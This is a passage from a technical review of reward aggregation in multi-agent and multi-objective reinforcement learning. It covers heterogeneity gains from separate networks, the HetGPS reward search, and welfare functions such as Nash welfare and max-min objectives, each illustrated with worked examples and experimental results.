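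With eight agents and eight tasks, the positive gains were again as predicted, but two pairs with a predicted gain of zero had negative gains. The gain was −0.094 ± 0.068 for a mean outside and a minimum inside, and −0.75 ± 0.5 for a maximum outside and a minimum inside. Under both rewards, the team earns something only if all eight agents pick the same task. Eight agents choosing at random do this about once in two million games, and training lasted 12 million games. Agents with a shared network face similar odds at first, but each update to the network moves all eight in the same direction. Amir and colleagues attribute the negative gains to slower learning and report that longer training moved both towards zero.

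Their table for eleven agents and two tasks contains the same two negative means, although they write that those results match the theory precisely. The repetition is probably a copying error. With a mean outside and a minimum inside, agreeing on a task is worth ½ with two tasks but only ⅛ with eight, so an identical shortfall of 0.094 would be a strange coincidence.

### Two agents and two goals

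In Multi-goal-capture, agents move through a flat space towards fixed goals. Each agent observes where the goals are relative to itself and chooses a force to move itself. With two goals, an agent's effort on one goal is its distance from the other goal divided by the sum of both distances. An agent on the first goal therefore has efforts of (1, 0), and an agent equally far from both has (½, ½). The team receives its reward at every step.

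The table shows the learned gains in this game and in two-against-two tag after 30 million frames, with nine seeds. The theoretical gains are for a single step, so only their signs and relative sizes can be compared with the learned gains.

| Outer | Inner | Goals, theory | Goals, learned | Tag, theory | Tag, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Minimum | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
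| Minimum | Mean | 0 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | ½ | 1.68 ± 0.24 |
| Minimum | Maximum | ½ | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 1 | 3.47 ± 0.23 |
| Mean | Minimum | 0 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 0 | −0.03 ± 0.04 |
| Mean | Mean | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
| Mean | Maximum | ½ | 0.12 ± 0.09 | ½ | 0.36 ± 1.44 |
| Maximum | Minimum | 0 | −0.08 ± 0.06 | 0 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
| Maximum | Mean | 0 | −0.07 ± 0.08 | 0 | −0.11 ± 0.18 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0 | −0.30 ± 0.15 |

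When the outer aggregator was a minimum and the inner one a maximum, the two agents that shared a network both steered to the midpoint between the goals. The midpoint corresponds to the even split, which is the best allocation under this reward for agents that must act alike.

The agents with separate networks went to one goal each, but they swung outwards first, which exaggerated the difference between their paths. They did this because the effort formula rewards distance from the other goal as well as closeness to the agent's own. An agent 1 metre from its own goal has an effort of 0.75 on that goal when the other goal is 3 metres away, and 0.8 when the other is 4 metres away.

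Both positive gains were well below ½. Amir and colleagues attribute the difference from the one-step game to movement, since the agents have to travel to their best positions.

They also explain why the gain was larger when the outer aggregator was a minimum. With a mean, two agents at the same spot earn ½ wherever they stand, so a shared network has little to learn. With a minimum, they earn ½ only when they are equally far from both goals. Part of the 0.21 gain therefore reflects how hard it is for identical agents to learn their best compromise.

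The negative gains appeared under rewards that are highest when all the agents go to the same goal. Amir and colleagues again blame slower learning by separate networks. They expect further training to close the gap, but have not shown that it does in this game.

### Tag

In the tag experiment, two chasers pursue two escapees among randomly placed obstacles. The escapees follow fixed rules. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 if it has caught that escapee by the current step and 0 otherwise. With a minimum as the outer aggregator and a maximum as the inner one, the team earns nothing until it has caught both escapees.

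Under that reward, the chasers with a shared network concentrated on one escapee, while those with separate networks went after both. The gain of 3.47 was about twice the 1.68 found when the outer aggregator was a minimum and the inner one was a mean, as the theory predicts.

The theory also predicts that a mean outside and a maximum inside will give the same gain as a minimum outside and a mean inside. The learned gain was only 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine runs. The standard error is therefore about 0.5, so the result is compatible with no gain. Given the spread, the shared network probably did better in some runs. Amir and colleagues write that the theory predicts exactly which aggregators will show a gain in tag, but their data do not show whether this is true for this pair.

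They also trained eight chasers against three escapees, with eight seeds. Two rewards for which the theory predicts a positive gain had gains of 1.243 and 0.112. Three other rewards had gains of −0.196 ± 0.053, −0.990 ± 1.025 and −3.709 ± 2.491. The theory also predicts a positive gain for an outer mean with an inner maximum, but that prediction failed, as this pair had the gain of −0.990.

Amir and colleagues attribute such gaps to the limits of learning methods. They are right that a badly trained team does not refute the theorems, which concern only the best allocations. But for the same reason, a designer with a large team and a fixed training budget can't rely on the theorems to decide whether separate networks are worth having.

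### Football

Only part of the reward in the football experiment has the nested form. Two learning agents start in midfield, with the ball between them and the goal. An opponent that follows fixed rules starts behind them and chases the ball. The nested part of the reward has two tasks, staying close to the ball and staying close to the opponent. The other part rewards the team for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent away from it.

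In another departure from the theory, each agent's two efforts don't add up to a fixed amount, because the formula divides each share of effort by the agent's distance from the ball or the opponent.

Amir and colleagues trained teams on four pairs of aggregators for 120 million frames, with six seeds, and raised the opponent's speed from zero to full during training. When the inner aggregator was a maximum, the gain was 1.76 ± 0.72 with a minimum as the outer aggregator and 1.18 ± 0.11 with a mean. When the agents had separate networks, one took the ball and the other blocked the opponent, whereas agents with a shared network both went for the ball or both went for the opponent.

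The other two pairs were controls to check whether football favours specialists under any reward. With a mean in both layers, the gain was 0.01 ± 0.07, which is good evidence that the choice of aggregators produced the gains. With a minimum in both layers, it was −0.08 ± 0.73, a spread too wide to conclude much from. Amir and colleagues caution that this is a single scenario and that others need testing.

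### How agents with one network can specialise

A neural network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so agents that share a network can act differently only if their observations differ. For example, both agents may learn the rule "if the other agent is nearer the left goal, take the right one" and end up at different goals. In the one-step games, the agents observe nothing, so they cannot act differently in this way.

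Amir and colleagues tested this in Multi-goal-capture, with a minimum as the outer aggregator and a maximum as the inner one. They gave the agents a sensor that detects other agents nearby, and increased its radius from 0 to 0.35 simulator units. As the radius grew, the agents with a shared network learned to go to different goals, and the learned gain shrank.

The reward in this experiment still favours agents that behave differently, so the theoretical gain is unchanged, but separate networks no longer give an advantage. A learned gain near zero can therefore mean either that specialists earn no more than identical agents or that agents with a shared network have already specialised. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what the agents do.

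Designers can also make observations differ by giving each agent its own number as an extra input, but the agents may ignore it. In *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Li, Wang and colleagues warned that sharing parameters may lead agents to behave alike and coordinate less well. They proposed adding a term to the training objective to encourage diversity.

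Specialisation through a shared network may also be fragile. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) call it "apparent heterogeneity" and describe it as brittle in real-world conditions. In their simulations and real-world experiments, agents trained with a method for heterogeneous teams coped better with noise, both in training and in deployment. One plausible reason is that when only a sensor distinguishes two agents, a fault in it can make them act alike again.

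### HetGPS: searching for rewards that need specialists

HetGPS, short for Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search, looks for rewards under which separate networks have the largest advantage. The designer leaves some parameters of the reward open, such as the t of a power sum in each layer, and the program adjusts them while two teams train. Each round has four steps:

1. The team with separate networks and the team with a shared network both play under the current reward.
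2. The program subtracts the return of the shared-network team from that of the other to get the learned gain.
3. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter this gain, and moves the parameters in the direction that increases it.
4. Both teams train on what they have just experienced.

The program can update the reward every few rounds while the teams train continuously, or alternate blocks of training with blocks of reward updates. If it moves the parameters in the opposite direction, it searches for rewards under which a shared network is enough.

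Amir and colleagues ran HetGPS in Multi-goal-capture with 13 seeds and 90 million frames. In one experiment, both layers were softmax-weighted means that started at t = 0, the ordinary mean. In another, both were power sums that started at t = 1, the ordinary sum, and could range from 0.3 to 6. In both experiments the inner parameter rose and the outer one fell, so the inner aggregator came to favour uneven efforts and the outer one came to favour even scores, in line with the theory's recommendation. The final softmax parameters varied widely between runs because changing a parameter makes almost no difference once it is above about 5 or below about −5.

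They also started the softmax version from the opposite combination, with t = −5 inside and t = 5 outside, using three seeds. After 50 million frames the parameters had switched signs, reaching about 13 inside and −10 outside. After 100 million they were about 23 and −17 and still growing in magnitude.

HetGPS can increase the gain by lowering the reward of identical agents, so a larger gain does not mean that any team performs better. In the one-step game with two agents, two tasks and power sums, a team of specialists and a team of identical agents both earn 2 when both exponents are 1. With an inner exponent of 6 and an outer exponent of 0.3, the limits of the search, specialists still earn 2 but identical agents earn at most 1.23, which makes the gain 0.77.

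The softmax search also led to a reward that breaks one of the theory's assumptions, because a softmax-weighted mean can fall when a score rises. With an outer parameter of −17, task scores of 0.5 and 0.575 give a total of 0.516. Raising the higher score to 1 lowers the total to 0.500, so a team under this reward has a slight incentive to hold back on the task it does better on.

HetGPS needs a differentiable simulator, such as VMAS, in which a program can trace how changing a parameter affects the reward through every step of a run. A training round of 60,000 frames took about 15 seconds without a reward update and about 20 seconds with one. Amir and colleagues suggest evolutionary search and other gradient-free methods for simulators that aren't differentiable, but did not test them. They also have no guarantee that HetGPS will converge, because the reward and both teams keep changing together.

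These experiments show that HetGPS can recover a known answer when it has only two reward parameters to adjust. The program would be more useful for problems the theory does not cover, such as finding layouts of walls and doorways that favour specialists, but these results are limited evidence that it would work there.

### Who does the work under a shared reward?

The learned gain is a difference between team rewards, so it does not show how evenly the agents shared the work. With a maximum as the inner aggregator, one agent per task is enough to earn the full reward. In the game with eleven agents and two tasks, the other nine agents add nothing but receive the same reward as those two. With a mean as the inner aggregator and a minimum as the outer one, the best teams put six agents on one task and five on the other, and an agent that leaves the smaller group lowers the reward.

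Practical systems often need only one agent per task. In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026), a target counts as covered once one drone or ground vehicle is close enough.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a similar reward for drones that monitor traffic. If two drones observe the same road at the same time, the second adds nothing. The value of observing a road drops to zero after each visit and then recovers, so a second visit soon after the first also adds little. After ℓ steps, the value has recovered to a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its full level, where β is the recovery rate. At β = 0.5, this fraction is 39% after one step and 86% after four.

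Their algorithm plans the drones' policies one after another. Each drone maximises what it adds to the routes of the drones before it, so it gains nothing by duplicating their work. The contributions can still be unequal, because the first drone can choose the most valuable roads and the last has to take what remains.

The method guarantees a fraction (1 − c)/(2 − c) of the best possible expected reward, apart from estimation error, where c measures how much older visits can reduce the value of a new one. For the traffic reward, c equals e^(−β(m+1)) if each drone remembers its last m positions. With β = 0.5 and a memory of three positions, c is 0.135 and the guarantee is 46%. If the roads never recover their value, c is 1 and the guarantee is zero.

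Another approach gives each agent credit for its own contribution. A difference evaluation does this by comparing the team's result with the result if that agent had taken some default action, such as staying still. In the rescue example, a third rescuer who does nothing while two others search the two buildings gets zero credit, even though the team reward is high.

Difference evaluations can also undervalue useful work. If the inner aggregator is a maximum and two rescuers each spend the full hour in the same building, removing either one leaves the team's reward unchanged, so both get zero credit for that building. Yet it would go unsearched if both left.

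*Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) extends difference evaluations to teams with several objectives. The method keeps a set of solutions that balance the objectives differently, and measures how much of the range of possible outcomes the set covers. An agent's credit is how much this coverage shrinks when a default replaces its actions.

In a simulated exploration task for rovers, the method improved performance by up to 20% when rewards were rare. The most valuable targets counted only if every rover observed them at the same time. In one comparison, a team trained with the new credit rule found these targets and scored 19.5 and 16.5 on the two objectives, while a team trained without it scored 15.5 on each.

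## How can one agent be made to serve several objectives evenly?

A single agent has no teammates to cover the objectives it neglects, so any balance between objectives has to come from its own policy. Suppose it can choose among three policies whose returns on two objectives are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Only (4, 4) serves both objectives, but an agent maximising a weighted sum, the most common outer aggregator, never chooses it.

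### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

With a weight of w between 0 and 1 on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the two weights is always at least ½, so at least one of the extreme outcomes scores 5 or more. The agent therefore chooses (0, 10) when w is below ½ and (10, 0) when w is above ½, and no weight makes it choose (4, 4).

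With equal weights, a weighted sum ranks rewards of (10, 0) above (4, 4), an example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023). The paper also describes a hypothetical delivery company whose agent neglects some customers. When the engineers raise the weights for those customers, the agent starts to neglect others instead.

The outcome (4, 4) is efficient by the usual standard. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. All three outcomes are on the front, because switching from any one to another makes at least one objective worse. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always selects a point on the front, but no such weights select (4, 4), because it lies below the straight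 line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

The front changes if the agent may randomise. Tossing a fair coin between the two extreme policies gives average returns of (5, 5), which dominate (4, 4). With other odds, the agent can reach any point on the line between the extremes, and this line is the new front. All its points total 10, so each maximises the equally weighted sum. A weighted sum can therefore reach the whole front in principle, although a single toss may still give one objective a return of zero.

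Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, show that this holds for a broad class of problems. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, endless runs and discounted rewards. Their policies are stationary, meaning that the probability of each action depends only on the current state. The set of average returns that such policies can achieve is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Earlier researchers had believed that the set was irregularly shaped.

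One way to prove this uses visit frequencies. The visit frequency of a state-action pair is the sum, over all steps, of the discounted probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action. To get the return on any objective, we multiply each pair's frequency by its reward and add up the results. The average of two policies' frequencies is always the frequencies of some third policy, so the third policy's returns lie midway between theirs. Every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, though the weight on an objective may have to be zero.

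### Why weighted sums still fail in practice

Even when the right weights exist, they may be of little use to a learning algorithm. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state environment. In the first state, the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in the second between (10, 1) and (5, 2). Whichever it chooses, it then stays or moves to the other state with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.5. The four deterministic policies give returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5) from the first state. The front consists of the straight edges that join the first three, and it passes above the fourth. The table shows what each weighted sum selects.

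| Weight on the first objective | Best returns |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Exactly 1/6 | Any point between (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8) |
| Between 1/6 and ½ | (6.5, 8) |
| Exactly ½ | Any point between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) |
| Above ½ | (12.5, 2) |

Suppose the designer wants equal returns. The best equal returns are (7.25, 7.25), but only a weight of exactly ½ can select them, and at that weight they tie with every other point on the edge. A weight of 0.49 selects (6.5, 8), and a weight of 0.51 selects (12.5, 2).

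Lu and colleagues therefore blame two features of existing methods. Most algorithms favour deterministic policies, which can reach only the corners of the front. For almost every choice of weights, the best point is a corner, so a tiny error in the weights moves the agent to a corner. Even with perfect weights, an algorithm may return any point on the edge.

To remedy this, Lu and colleagues add the same bonus, αf(p), to the reward for every objective. Here p is the list of action probabilities in the current state, f is a strongly concave function and α sets the bonus's strength. A strongly concave function has at least a fixed amount of downward curvature everywhere, so a mixture of two different lists of probabilities gets a larger bonus than the average of their two bonuses. For f, they use entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the straight edges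 of the front outwards. Each set of positive weights then has exactly one best point, which moves only slightly when the weights change slightly.

We can see the effect by making the three outcomes the actions of a one-step problem. With an entropy bonus, the best policy picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(S/α), where S is the outcome's weighted sum. The table gives the average returns, excluding the entropy bonus.

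| Strength α | Equal weights | Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any point between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (10, 0) |
| 1 | (4.84, 4.84) | (6.85, 2.87) |
| 5 | (4.71, 4.71) | (5.06, 4.36) |

A stronger bonus makes the result less sensitive to the weights but lowers the returns. The total at equal weights falls from 10 to 9.69 and then to 9.42, because the bonus rewards randomness and so the agent sometimes picks (4, 4).

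Lu and colleagues built this bonus into an algorithm called CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning). One network receives the weights as an input and learns a policy for each setting. They tested it on four simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with five seeds each, and created several objectives by splitting the usual reward into its components. On all four robots, CAPQL earned a higher weighted return than three versions of earlier weighted-sum methods. Two of those versions could choose only among five values for each part of an action, which probably held them back. The third had continuous actions, and its results varied much more between seeds than CAPQL's. On Hopper, raising α from 0.02 made learning faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance dropped.

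These tests measured weighted returns, so they show that CAPQL performs well for the weights it is given. A designer who wants even returns still has to find the weights that produce them.

### Welfare functions

A designer can instead choose an outer aggregator that favours balance directly, such as a welfare function from economics, with objectives in place of people. The table lists the main ones for nonnegative returns v₁, ..., v_n, with their scores for the three outcomes. All are symmetric, so (10, 0) and (0, 10) get the same score.

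| Welfare function | Formula | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(v₁, ..., v_n) | 0 | 4 |
| Nash welfare | (v₁ × ... × v_n)^(1/n) | 0 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini, weights ⅔ and ⅓ | w₁v₍₁₎ + ... + w_n v₍n₎ | 3.33 | 4 |
| Power mean, p = ½ | ((v₁^p + ... + v_n^p)/n)^(1/p) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Power mean, p = 1 | The ordinary mean | 5 | 4 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | The same formula with p = 2 | 7.07 | 4 |

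Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which is the power mean at p = 0. Some authors use the plain product or the sum of logarithms instead, which rank outcomes in the same way. If the agent scores zero on one objective, Nash welfare is zero, however well the agent does on the others.

In the generalised Gini formula, v₍₁₎ is the lowest return, v₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on. The weights decrease, so the worst-served objective always gets the largest weight. With weights ⅔ and ⅓, the returns (10, 0) score ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 10 = 3.33. Trying every assignment of the weights to the objectives and keeping the lowest weighted sum gives the same result. The minimum return is the lowest weighted sum over all possible weights, not just reorderings of one fixed set.

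A Schur-concave aggregator does not necessarily select (4, 4), because extremes such as (10, 0) have a larger total. Among power means, (4, 4) wins only when p is below about 0.76. At p = 0.9, (10, 0) scores 4.63 and (4, 4) scores 4. The generalised Gini function selects (4, 4) only if the weight on the better-served objective is below 0.4. With weights of 0.55 on the worse-served objective and 0.45 on the better-served one, (10, 0) scores 4.5 and (4, 4) again scores 4. The choice of p or the Gini weights sets how much total return the designer would give up for balance.

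With p = 2, the power mean gives the extremes a score of 7.07, higher than the 5 it gives the coin toss's average of (5, 5). This gives the agent a reason to drop one objective, even if the designer chose the power mean to give credit for good results on every objective.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for Nash welfare from four axioms:

- Improving one objective without harming another must raise the score.
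- Swapping the objectives must not change the score.
- A comparison between two policies may depend only on the ratios of their returns on each objective.
- If one policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two must score the same as it does.

They prove that, with at least four actions in every state, only Nash welfare satisfies all four axioms, up to a transformation that preserves its ranking. The minimum violates the first axiom, because it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, and also the third. The generalised Gini function violates only the third. How much these violations matter depends on whether the designer cares about ratios, and a guaranteed minimum level of safety, for example, is not a ratio.

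Maximising Nash welfare also protects the worst-served objective less strictly than maximising the minimum does. Mandal and Gan show that the best policy under Nash welfare gives each of n objectives at least 1/n of the return that objective gets under the policy with the highest minimum, and that no better guarantee is possible. An objective could therefore lose up to half of that return when there are two objectives, and up to 90% when there are ten.

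### Curvature compounds across layers

The inner aggregator may already have bent the relation between effort and score, and for a single agent the curves of the two layers combine. Suppose it divides one unit of effort among several tasks, so that task j gets x_j. If the score of a task is its effort to the power t, and the outer layer raises each score to the power s and adds the results, the reward is

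R = (x₁^t)^s + ... + (x_M^t)^s = x₁^(ts) + ... + x_M^(ts).

The agent's choice depends only on the product ts. Putting everything into one task earns 1, and an even split among M tasks earns M^(1 − ts). The even split is therefore best when ts is below 1, and putting everything into one task is best when ts is above 1. The table shows some cases for two tasks.

| Inner power t | Outer power s | Product ts | One task | Even split |
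|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ½ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | ¼ | 0.75 | 1 | 1.19 |
| ½ | 3/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.19 |

With t = 3 and s = ½, concentrating effort on one objective is best, even though the outer layer favours balance. An inner power of 3 gives effort increasing returns, as when a rescuer spends most of the first half hour clearing a way in. Half the effort yields only an eighth of the full score, and the square root in the outer layer does not make up for this. In the table's last row, the outer layer favours uneven scores, but diminishing returns to effort make the even split best.

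The same reward that leads a single agent to abandon one task leads a team of two to cover both. Suppose two agents share the two tasks, with t = 3 and s = ½, and the inner aggregator adds the cubes of their efforts. The team earns 2 if each agent specialises in a different task, 1.41 if both work on the same task, and 1 if each splits its time evenly. A designer who tests a reward on a team therefore can't assume that it will work for a single agent.

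Some outer aggregators avoid this effect. Under a power mean with an exponent of zero or less, an even split is best for any positive t. This family includes Nash welfare and, as a limit, the minimum. The generalised Gini function can still favour concentration. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓ and t = 3, concentration scores 0.33 and an even split scores 0.125.

Balancing tasks can lower the total score when effort has increasing returns. At t = 3, an even split gives each task a score of 0.125, for a total of 0.25, whereas concentrating on one task gives a total of 1. A designer who chooses to maximise the minimum score therefore gives up three quarters of the possible total.

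### Learning to maximise Nash welfare

When designers know the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, they can efficiently find the policy that maximises the minimum, the generalised Gini function or the Nash welfare of the average returns. Mandal and Gan do this by searching over visit frequencies instead of policies.

An agent that has to learn the transition probabilities makes mistakes, and its regret is the total welfare it loses over T training episodes compared with the best policy. Mandal and Gan prove an upper bound on their algorithm's regret that grows with H^(n+1) under Nash welfare, where H is the number of steps per episode and n the number of objectives. For the minimum and the generalised Gini function, the bound grows only with H², regardless of n. They also prove that some exponential growth in n is unavoidable under Nash welfare. Much of the difference arises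 because they define Nash welfare as the product of n returns, each as large as H, so it can reach H^n. As a share of that maximum, the upper bound grows only in proportion to n.

Fan and colleagues study the harder goal of maximising the average Nash welfare of individual episodes. They prove that this problem is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within some fixed margin of the optimum, even if the environment is small and has no randomness. The proof uses an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time. Each state is an item, and each action gives it to one of n users who value it differently. Allocating such items to maximise Nash welfare was already known to be hard, and an efficient way to find the best policy would also solve that problem.

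Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each action in each state, also needs changes. In a standard problem, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them. When a non-linear welfare function scores the episode's totals, past rewards can change which action is best. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with generalised Gini weights of 0.8 on the lower value and 0.2 on the higher. The agent has already collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). On future rewards alone, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. But adding (0, 10) brings the total to (10, 10), which scores 10, while adding (5, 5) brings it to (15, 5), which scores 7. The agent should therefore choose (0, 10).

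An agent that ignores past rewards can perform much worse than one that remembers them. Fan and colleagues describe a problem in which one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to everyone except one user of its choice. An agent that remembers who received the first reward can leave out that user, so everyone ends with 1. An agent that forgets achieves an average Nash welfare of 1/n.

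Welfare Q-learning changes Q-learning in two ways. It stores a list of expected future returns for each action, one per objective, and its updates use the next action whose list has the highest welfare. When it acts, it adds the rewards collected so far in the episode to each list before comparing their welfare.

Fan and colleagues claim that the stored values always converge, but their proof requires every update to bring two different tables of values closer together, which fails when actions are nearly tied. Suppose one table values two actions at (10.1, 1) and (1, 10), and another values them at (10, 1) and (1, 10.1). No entry differs by more than 0.1, but the tables favour different actions, so with a discount factor of 0.9 an update can leave entries more than 8 apart. The general guarantee therefore doesn't hold as stated. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that convergence would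 not make the policy optimal.

They tested the algorithm over 50 runs in two grid worlds. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of places, and each pair is an objective. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords that appear at random. They compared the algorithm with the weighted sum whose weights gave the best Nash welfare, a policy that alternates between objectives at the best interval, and a version of itself that ignores past rewards.

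Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both worlds. The weighted sum had the lowest in the taxi world, because no weights led the taxi to serve every pair. The weighted sum had the highest total reward there and Welfare Q-learning the second highest, though Fan and colleagues show the size of the gap only in graphs. Alternating between objectives came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, where switching every 227 steps worked best. It did less well in the gathering world, where the agent passed by nearby resources of the wrong type. Welfare Q-learning learned more slowly as the number of objectives grew.

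### Learning the weights

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but lets the algorithm find the weights. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) use it in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to maximise the lowest average return across the objectives. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum as low as possible. By a standard result from linear programming, this value equals the highest achievable minimum.

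In the three-outcome example, the best weighted sum is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). It is lowest at w = ½, where it equals 5, which is what the coin toss gives each objective. These weights give the correct value but don't identify the correct policy. A deterministic policy trained with them may settle on (10, 0), whose minimum is 0. Park and colleagues show the same problem with repeated rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1).

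Like Lu and colleagues, they add an entropy bonus to break the tie. In their example, as the bonus shrinks, the best policy under it approaches choosing (3, 0) and (0, 3) with equal probability. Their algorithm alternates between training the policy and adjusting the weights. For each adjustment, it makes 20 copies of its value estimates, trains each briefly with slightly different weights, and fits a straight line to the results to find which change in the weights lowers the value.

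They ran it with five seeds in Four-Room, a maze with one item of type 1 and three items of type 2, clustered near different exits. The table gives the average returns.

| Method | Type 1 (at most 1) | Type 2 (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min with learned weights | 0.96 | 2.88 | 3.84 |
| Averaged reward | 0.76 | 2.56 | 3.32 |
| Earlier minimum-based Q-learning | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.24 |

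The max-min method was better on both objectives, so raising the minimum did not reduce total reward. This maze is a favourable case, since an agent can collect all four items and the objectives do not really conflict. The earlier method did poorly, which shows a practical difficulty with using the minimum. That method applies the minimum directly to its estimates, which start at zero, so the agent learns little until it has found both types of item. Park and colleagues avoid this because each weighted sum rewards progress on either type.

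The traffic-light test was harder, with a separate objective for waiting times from each of four directions. More cars came from the north and south, and the algorithm learned weights of 0.43 and 0.30 for those directions, against 0.15 and 0.12 for east and west. The standard deviation across the four returns was 174.8, compared with 937.2 for the averaged reward. Switching off the weight learning widened the gap between directions again, which is good evidence that the weights produced the balance. Park and colleagues give no figure for the total waiting time.

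Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, extend the idea to welfare functions with strictly concave terms and to agents that learn only from recorded data. Their method maximises u(J₁) + ... + u(J_n), where J_i is the average return on objective i. They use a family called α-fairness, whose α is unrelated to the strength of an entropy bonus:

u(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or ln x when α = 1.

α-fairness ranks outcomes in the same order as the power mean with p = 1 − α, so α = 0 gives the plain sum and α = 1 gives Nash welfare.

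At the best policy, the implied weight on each objective is the slope of u at that objective's return. For Nash welfare this slope is 1/J_i, so halving an objective's return doubles its weight. FairDICE learns these weights together with the policy, which adds one number to learn per objective.

Even these weights alone do not determine the policy. Kim and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose rewards are (1, 4) and (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when the agent takes the first action 58% of the time, which gives average returns of (1.83, 2.75). With the implied weights of 0.545 and 0.364, both actions have a weighted sum of 2, so every policy scores equally well. FairDICE avoids this tie because it already penalises policies that differ greatly from the recorded data. The penalty is strictly convex, so subtracting it leaves a single best policy, much as adding entropy does in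 CAPQL.

In a version of Four-Room with three goals, Kim and colleagues trained on 300 runs of an agent that had moved at random. They measured evenness with Jain's index, (J₁ + ... + J_n)²/(n(J₁² + ... + J_n²)), which is 1 when all objectives get equal returns and 1/n when one objective gets all the return. Training for the highest total gave a total return of 0.086 and an index of 0.500. Training for Nash welfare instead made the returns nearly equal, with an index of 0.996, and lowered the total return by about 5%, to 0.082.

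FairDICE's developers also tested it on recorded data from simulated robots, using five tasks with two objectives and one with three. It matched or exceeded the best Nash welfare that existing weighted-sum methods reached across 30 sets of weights, or 50 for the task with three objectives. The developers note that the results depend on the quality of the data and the strength of the penalty. The method requires concave functions, so it can't be used with a power mean at p = 2.

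### Fair policies for many preferences

Designers may not know in advance how strongly users will want to protect the worst-served objective. Siddique and colleagues train one network for many sets of generalised Gini weights, so that a user can choose the weights later. They argue that the search for policies can stay within the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives.

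The three-outcome example shows that this is true only if randomised policies count. Among deterministic policies, the set contains just the two extremes. With Gini weights of ⅔ and ⅓, each extreme scores 3.33, while (4, 4), which is outside the set, scores 4. If the agent may randomise, the set also includes the coin toss, which scores 5.

Siddique and colleagues built three versions of their method. The basic one replaces the weighted sum in the existing Envelope algorithm with the generalised Gini function. The second also tracks the rewards collected so far, and the third, the most complete, also randomises its actions. They ran all three with five seeds in simulations of species conservation (two objectives), resource gathering (three) and web advertising (seven).

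All three had higher Gini welfare than the earlier methods in every simulation. The table instead shows hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a method's policies dominate. Hypervolume measures how good the available trade-offs are but not how even they are. The units differ between columns.

| Method | Species | Resources | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
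| Gini only | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| Gini with past rewards | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| Gini with past rewards and randomising | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

Replacing the weighted sum did not by itself improve the trade-offs. The gains in the species and resource simulations came with memory and randomisation. In advertising, the differences are far smaller than the spread between runs. Siddique and colleagues show total rewards only in graphs. In resource gathering, the randomising version collected more in total and had the highest Gini welfare, but spread its resources less evenly than the other two versions. Generalised Gini welfare rises with the total as well as with balance, so a higher score does not always mean a more even result.

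## Does it matter whether scores are combined at each step, each episode or on average?

The choice matters unless the designer combines the objectives with a weighted sum. For the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the minimum of the average returns is 5, but the average of the minimums is 0, because one objective gets 0 on every toss. A guaranteed (4, 4) scores 4 either way, so the coin toss beats it only if the designer averages before taking the minimum.

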